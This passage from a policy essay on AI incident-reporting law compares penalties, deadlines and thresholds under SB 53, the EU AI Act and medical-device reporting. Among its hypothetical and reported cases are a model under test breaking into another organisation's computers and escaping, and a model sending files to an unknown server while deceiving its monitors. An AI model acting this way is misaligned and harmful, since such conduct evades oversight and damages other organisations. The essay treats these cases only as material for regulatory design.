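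The comparison with aviation is weaker for companies than for individuals. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake may die with the passengers, so pilots have good reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine. An AI company may suffer little when its model harms a stranger. A reasonable rule would therefore give nearly complete protection to an engineer who reports a mistake and still penalize the company, but less than if it had stayed silent.

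The size of the penalty for failing to report affects whether a developer can expect to save money by hiding an incident. Suppose a developer breaks its own framework, and reporting the resulting incident would certainly reveal this. If it reports, it pays the maximum of $1 million for the framework violation. If it hides the incident and investigators find out, it pays $2 million, because failing to report is a second violation. Based on expected penalties alone, hiding the incident is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. If the maximum for failing to report were $10 million, discovery would cost $11 million, and hiding the incident would be cheaper only if that chance were below about 9%.

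SB 53 sets the same maximum for both violations, so a developer that expects not to be caught has little reason to report. Article 99(7) of the AI Act gives companies more reason to report because a company that reports its own breach may get a smaller fine. But the article doesn't guarantee any particular reduction, so a cautious lawyer may not rely on it.

### Which of failures A to D could be punished?

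Failure A, the triage error that leads to one patient's death, is punishable only if it reveals a breach. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, an authority could fine a provider that had skipped the required testing or failed to correct a known fault. British prosecutors would also need to show that senior managers contributed substantially to a gross breach, for example by keeping the system running after doctors warned that it was missing heart attacks. If the provider had tested the system properly and nobody could have foreseen the error, the death would probably go unpunished.

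Failure B, the hiring tool that wrongly rejects 40,000 applicants from one ethnic group, is easier to punish because the result itself may be illegal. European discrimination law can make an employer liable for an unjustified difference in outcomes even if nobody intended it. A large fine under the AI Act would depend on whether the provider checked its data for bias, as the Act will require, and whether anyone saw the pattern and released the tool anyway. The number of people affected would increase the fine.

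A five-hour payment outage like Failure C usually breaks no rule, and the bank's quick refund would count in its favour. The bank could still face a penalty if it missed DORA's deadline for reporting the outage, or if it had ignored repeated warnings that the payment assistant was about to fail.

Failure D, the break-in by a model under test, did no lasting damage, but the developer's conduct might still be punishable. The company would be hard to convict of hacking, because such offences usually require a person to have gained access intentionally. It could be penalised under SB 53 if it had promised in its framework to isolate dangerous tests and did not do so. The Commission could fine it under Article 101 if it had negligently failed to assess or reduce the risk, provided that the AI Act covers the test. In either case, evidence that the developer had carried on testing after an earlier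 escape by the model would matter much more than how little damage was done.

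## Who classifies an incident, and where the line should sit

The company responsible for a failure usually decides whether to report it before a court or regulator decides whether it deserves punishment. The company often has to choose before it knows what went wrong or who was harmed. It also has reasons to hope that the failure falls below the reporting threshold, since a report can lead to an investigation, bad publicity or a lawsuit.

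### When a company becomes aware

California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. But a developer can discover an event long before it learns that the event meets the legal definition. Suppose an engineer notices on 5 March that a model has sent files to an unknown server. On 20 April, internal investigators conclude that the model deceived its monitors and that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report is due on 20 March if the 15 days run from the engineer's discovery, and on 5 May if they run from the investigators' conclusion. Developers would have a reason to investigate slowly under the second reading, but the first would require a report before anyone knows that the event qualifies.

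The people who first notice a failure may also work outside the company that developed the AI. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. During those days, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, though OpenAI held records that could identify the source. California's emergency office later said that the breach was below SB 53's threshold, but it could consider the question only because the companies had gone public.

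SB 53's deception category also depends on facts that often only a report could establish, as Arnold and Llerena point out. They also warn about duties that depend on the result of a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid the duty by assessing less.

A vague definition makes it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim give the example of American rules that did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave the regulator confusing answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

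### What hospitals and device makers leave out

The best evidence on self-classification comes from medicine. Inspectors from the US health department (HHS) identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. They then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events, and 154 hospitals replied about 266 of them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) puts the share of missed events at 49%, with a further 16% unclear. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

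Hospitals do not appear to be concealing most of the patient harm events they miss. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff saw 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm. Another 16% did not meet the hospital's own criteria, and several hospitals required a report only after a serious injury or death. Staff found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. An AI company could similarly dismiss false answers as a known limitation of chatbots, or attribute a patient's death after a wrong triage score to the patient's existing illness.

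Even when hospitals recorded an event, the authorities often did not learn of it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 recorded events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, but they reported only 5. They also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that a lower threshold would not have solved the problem, since hospitals often failed to report events that met the existing one.

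Makers of medical devices must report to the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and devices. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021) explains that the reporter chooses whether to label an event a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else, but must label a death as a death if its cause is unknown. Researchers used software to look for deaths in the text of the reports, and about 17% of those they found had a different label, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA replied that a word such as "death" in a report does not automatically make the event a death for its database, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. The FDA's caution about counting words is fair, but it does not explain every case, because the rule on unknown causes leaves reporters little doubt about which label to use.

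Companies also report late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.43 million device reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within the 30-day limit. The press release says that more than 1.2 million missed the deadline, but 685,094 of those had missing or invalid dates. About 600,000, or 13.5% of all reports, were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the average is a poor guide to a typical company. The researchers could not tell why manufacturers were late.

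Individuals report even less. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45% of health workers had encountered a harmful event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and the two figures come from slightly different groups of surveys.

A reporting system can miss deaths even when it is overloaded with reports. The FDA receives more than it can easily use. Of the 4.43 million reports in the BMJ study, 65% concerned malfunctions and 0.3% concerned deaths. Kinard, a critic quoted by ICIJ, said the FDA had accumulated 11.8 million device reports without hiring enough staff to keep up.

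No comparable figures exist for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024 and that it is unclear how well the agency's database records problems specific to them. California's first official summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

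### Checking the company's judgment

A law can leave a company less discretion by requiring a report as soon as it suspects an incident. The FDA's rule on unknown causes of death and the EU AI Act's rule on deaths both do this. Wei and Heim suggest that companies could report severe incidents soon after discovery and add the results of their investigation later. Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. The developer in the example above could then send two sentences by 20 March and withdraw them in April if the suspicion proved wrong. Requiring reports on suspicion leads to more false alarms, and it doesn't stop a company from avoiding suspicion by not monitoring its models.

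Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have limited power to refine what companies must report, because an event that surprises everyone today may soon be well understood. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts advising Governor Newsom (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), similarly recommends ways to update thresholds in general, including both their values and the quantities lawmakers measure. California gave no agency the power to refine its definition of a critical safety incident. NHTSA, by contrast, has amended its order on automated-vehicle crashes three times since 2021.

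An agency with this power could also raise the threshold under pressure from industry. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related complaint about a proposed federal framework, in which a government AI centre would develop the measurements that are still missing together with the companies it measures. Such pressure would be easier to see if the agency had to publish its reasons for raising the threshold and the reports it expects to stop receiving as a result.

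Independent evaluators could check how companies apply a definition. The hospital figures exist only because inspectors examined the cases themselves instead of relying on the hospitals' reports. An evaluator could classify a random sample of a developer's internal alerts and compare the results with the developer's own classifications. This seems the best remedy for narrow readings of the definition, because the company would not know in advance which decisions the evaluator would check. But it requires fuller access than METR and Redwood Research had when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

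Employees and outsiders can report failures that a company has wrongly dismissed. Legal protection helps employees, though Wei and Heim cite research in which people feared being identified even when the reporting system was anonymous. Outsiders add information that no single reporter has. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the American aviation regulator, with at least ten smaller reporting systems supplementing the main one. Sidhu and colleagues cite research finding that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI.

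However, few people think of telling the government. In a European Commission poll described by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product and reported it went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority. Most complaints about AI will probably go to companies too, which then have to classify them. An authority could rely less on the companies' classifications by asking for regular totals of all the complaints they receive, including those they consider unimportant.

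### What an extra warning must be worth

Even perfect classification would not show how low the threshold should be. Lowering it pays if:

extra true warnings × value of each > extra reports × cost of each

A true warning here is a report that lets someone prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. The burden of a report includes the work it creates for both the company and the authority.

Suppose a lower threshold would produce 200 more reports a year, each costing 5,000 euros, and 4 of them would be true warnings. The reports would cost 1 million euros in total, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if each true warning is worth more than 250,000 euros. Governments usually value a prevented death at well over a million euros, so a warning that saved a life would easily be worth that much. A warning that prevented another payment outage like failure C would be worth less, because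 that outage cost the bank 120,000 euros.

A legislator should apply the test to each further step, because later steps usually bring in more reports for every true warning. The figures in this table are invented.

| Events added at each step | Extra reports | Extra true warnings | Minimum value per warning if a report costs 5,000 euros | Minimum value per warning if a report costs 500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
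| Serious injuries | 50 | 5 | 50,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Break-ins by a model, even without harm | 200 | 4 | 250,000 euros | 25,000 euros |
| Every malfunction | 5,000 | 10 | 2.5 million euros | 250,000 euros |

If a warning is worth 500,000 euros and each report costs 5,000, the legislator should stop after the second step. If a short form reduces the cost to 500 euros, the legislator should also take the third. The saving may be smaller than it looks, since a short form can leave out the detail that would have revealed a danger. A lower threshold can also make the authority miss warnings it would previously have noticed, because an official who can read 50 reports closely may overlook an important one among 5,000.

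A company that made this calculation for itself would set the threshold too high, because it pays for preparing the report while most of the benefit goes to strangers and its competitors' customers.

The value of a warning is hardest to estimate when the worst outcomes are rare. If one warning in 10,000 would prevent a disaster costing 5 billion euros, the average warning is worth 500,000 euros, and the second step in the table pays for itself even with the expensive form. If the rate is one in 100,000, the average warning is worth only 50,000 euros and that step does not pay for itself. We cannot learn from experience which rate is right, because even at the higher one, four extra warnings a year would prevent a disaster only once every 2,500 years on average.

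Singer and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A reporting duty is one of the less burdensome ways to address this dilemma, because the reports supply evidence. They can show how many extra reports a threshold produces, what they cost and how often they reveal something new, even if the probability of a disaster remains a guess. This favours starting with a low threshold, provided someone later checks whether the reports were useful.

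### Where different people would draw the line

Arnold and Llerena favour a wide trigger for light reports and narrower triggers for more burdensome disclosures. They argue that the state laws could cover many more events because they require so little information in a report. In their view, deception or loss of control should be sufficient to require a report, but not necessary. They suggest also requiring reports of information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security.

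The cost comparison supports them, because a report that costs less to file needs to produce fewer warnings to be worthwhile. But the company would also have to interpret the word "unexpected", and a developer that claimed to have foreseen every kind of misbehaviour might have very little to report.

A short list of events that companies must always report would avoid much of this argument. The list could follow the smallpox rule in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which also covers SARS and new influenzas that infect people. Gomez and colleagues based the immediate-escalation step of their test on that rule.

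A laboratory can test a sample for smallpox, but no test shows that a developer has lost control of a model. A list of AI incidents would therefore be easier to apply if it named things engineers can observe, such as a copy of the weights on an outside server or a model's entry into another organisation's computers. A list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so the health regulations also require governments to assess unlisted events, partly by asking whether an event is serious and whether it is unusual or unexpected.

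Others would extend reporting to near misses. Such schemes are usually voluntary, and Wei and Heim find agreement among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules go further and require no-blame investigations of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

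According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, the FDA requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again, so the rule covers many near misses. In the BMJ study, the FDA received about 210 malfunction reports for every report of a death. Voluntary reporting can instead produce too few reports, as it did when hospitals volunteered only 7 of 79 events. A legislator could require reports of a few dangerous kinds of near miss and leave the rest voluntary.

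Others defend a high threshold because it limits the burden on small companies and agencies. A start-up may have no lawyer to write reports, and a state office with a handful of analysts cannot investigate hundreds of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls for timely notice of "actionable information" to the right people. This is a reasonable objection to collecting reports that nobody can use, though it does not require a high threshold.

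Overload is a stronger argument against a low threshold for all AI systems than against one for frontier models, which only a few companies train. Even so, one company can have many incidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control. An office could read that many short notices in a few days, though it could not investigate them all. Arnold and Llerena point out that information is worth little if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They would share it with federal officials and others who can act on it. If the agency lacks expertise, that seems better than never collecting the information.

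Failure D, the break-in by a model under test, is the clearest case for lowering the threshold. SB 53's high threshold would miss it, but a wide trigger, a suitable list or a near-miss duty would catch it. None of these designs would reliably catch failure B, the biased hiring tool, unless the law also made companies look for bias.

### Fixed rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most of the answer in advance, from standards, which leave more to judgment. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that happen often. Standards suit rare and varied situations, where a drafter would probably choose the wrong number.

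Companies can exploit both vague and clear rules. The carmakers took advantage of a vague requirement, and companies that lost encrypted data took advantage of a clear exemption. But a gap in a clear rule is easier to find and close, while a dispute over a vague term may start again with every incident.

The test for whether a company must send its first report works best when it relies on numbers (including changes in the rate of a known harm) and observable events. The company applies the test itself, within days, and has a stake in the answer, but an outsider can later check its figures against its records.

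Judgment is more useful after the report arrives. Deciding whether other systems share a weakness, whether to investigate and how large a penalty should be requires context that numbers can't provide. The authority can ask for more facts before it decides, and it usually has less to gain than the company from calling a failure minor. However, Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid inviting reports that could make them look bad, which is a reason to let another body see the reports too.

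A trigger made up only of numbers and listed events would still miss new kinds of failure. The law could catch some of them by using the developer's own reaction as evidence. It could require a short report if a developer stops a test, withdraws a model or alerts its board because of something a model did, even if the event is on no list. An authority could verify that this had happened without deciding what counts as "serious". But a developer might hesitate to stop a dangerous test if stopping it meant filing a report.
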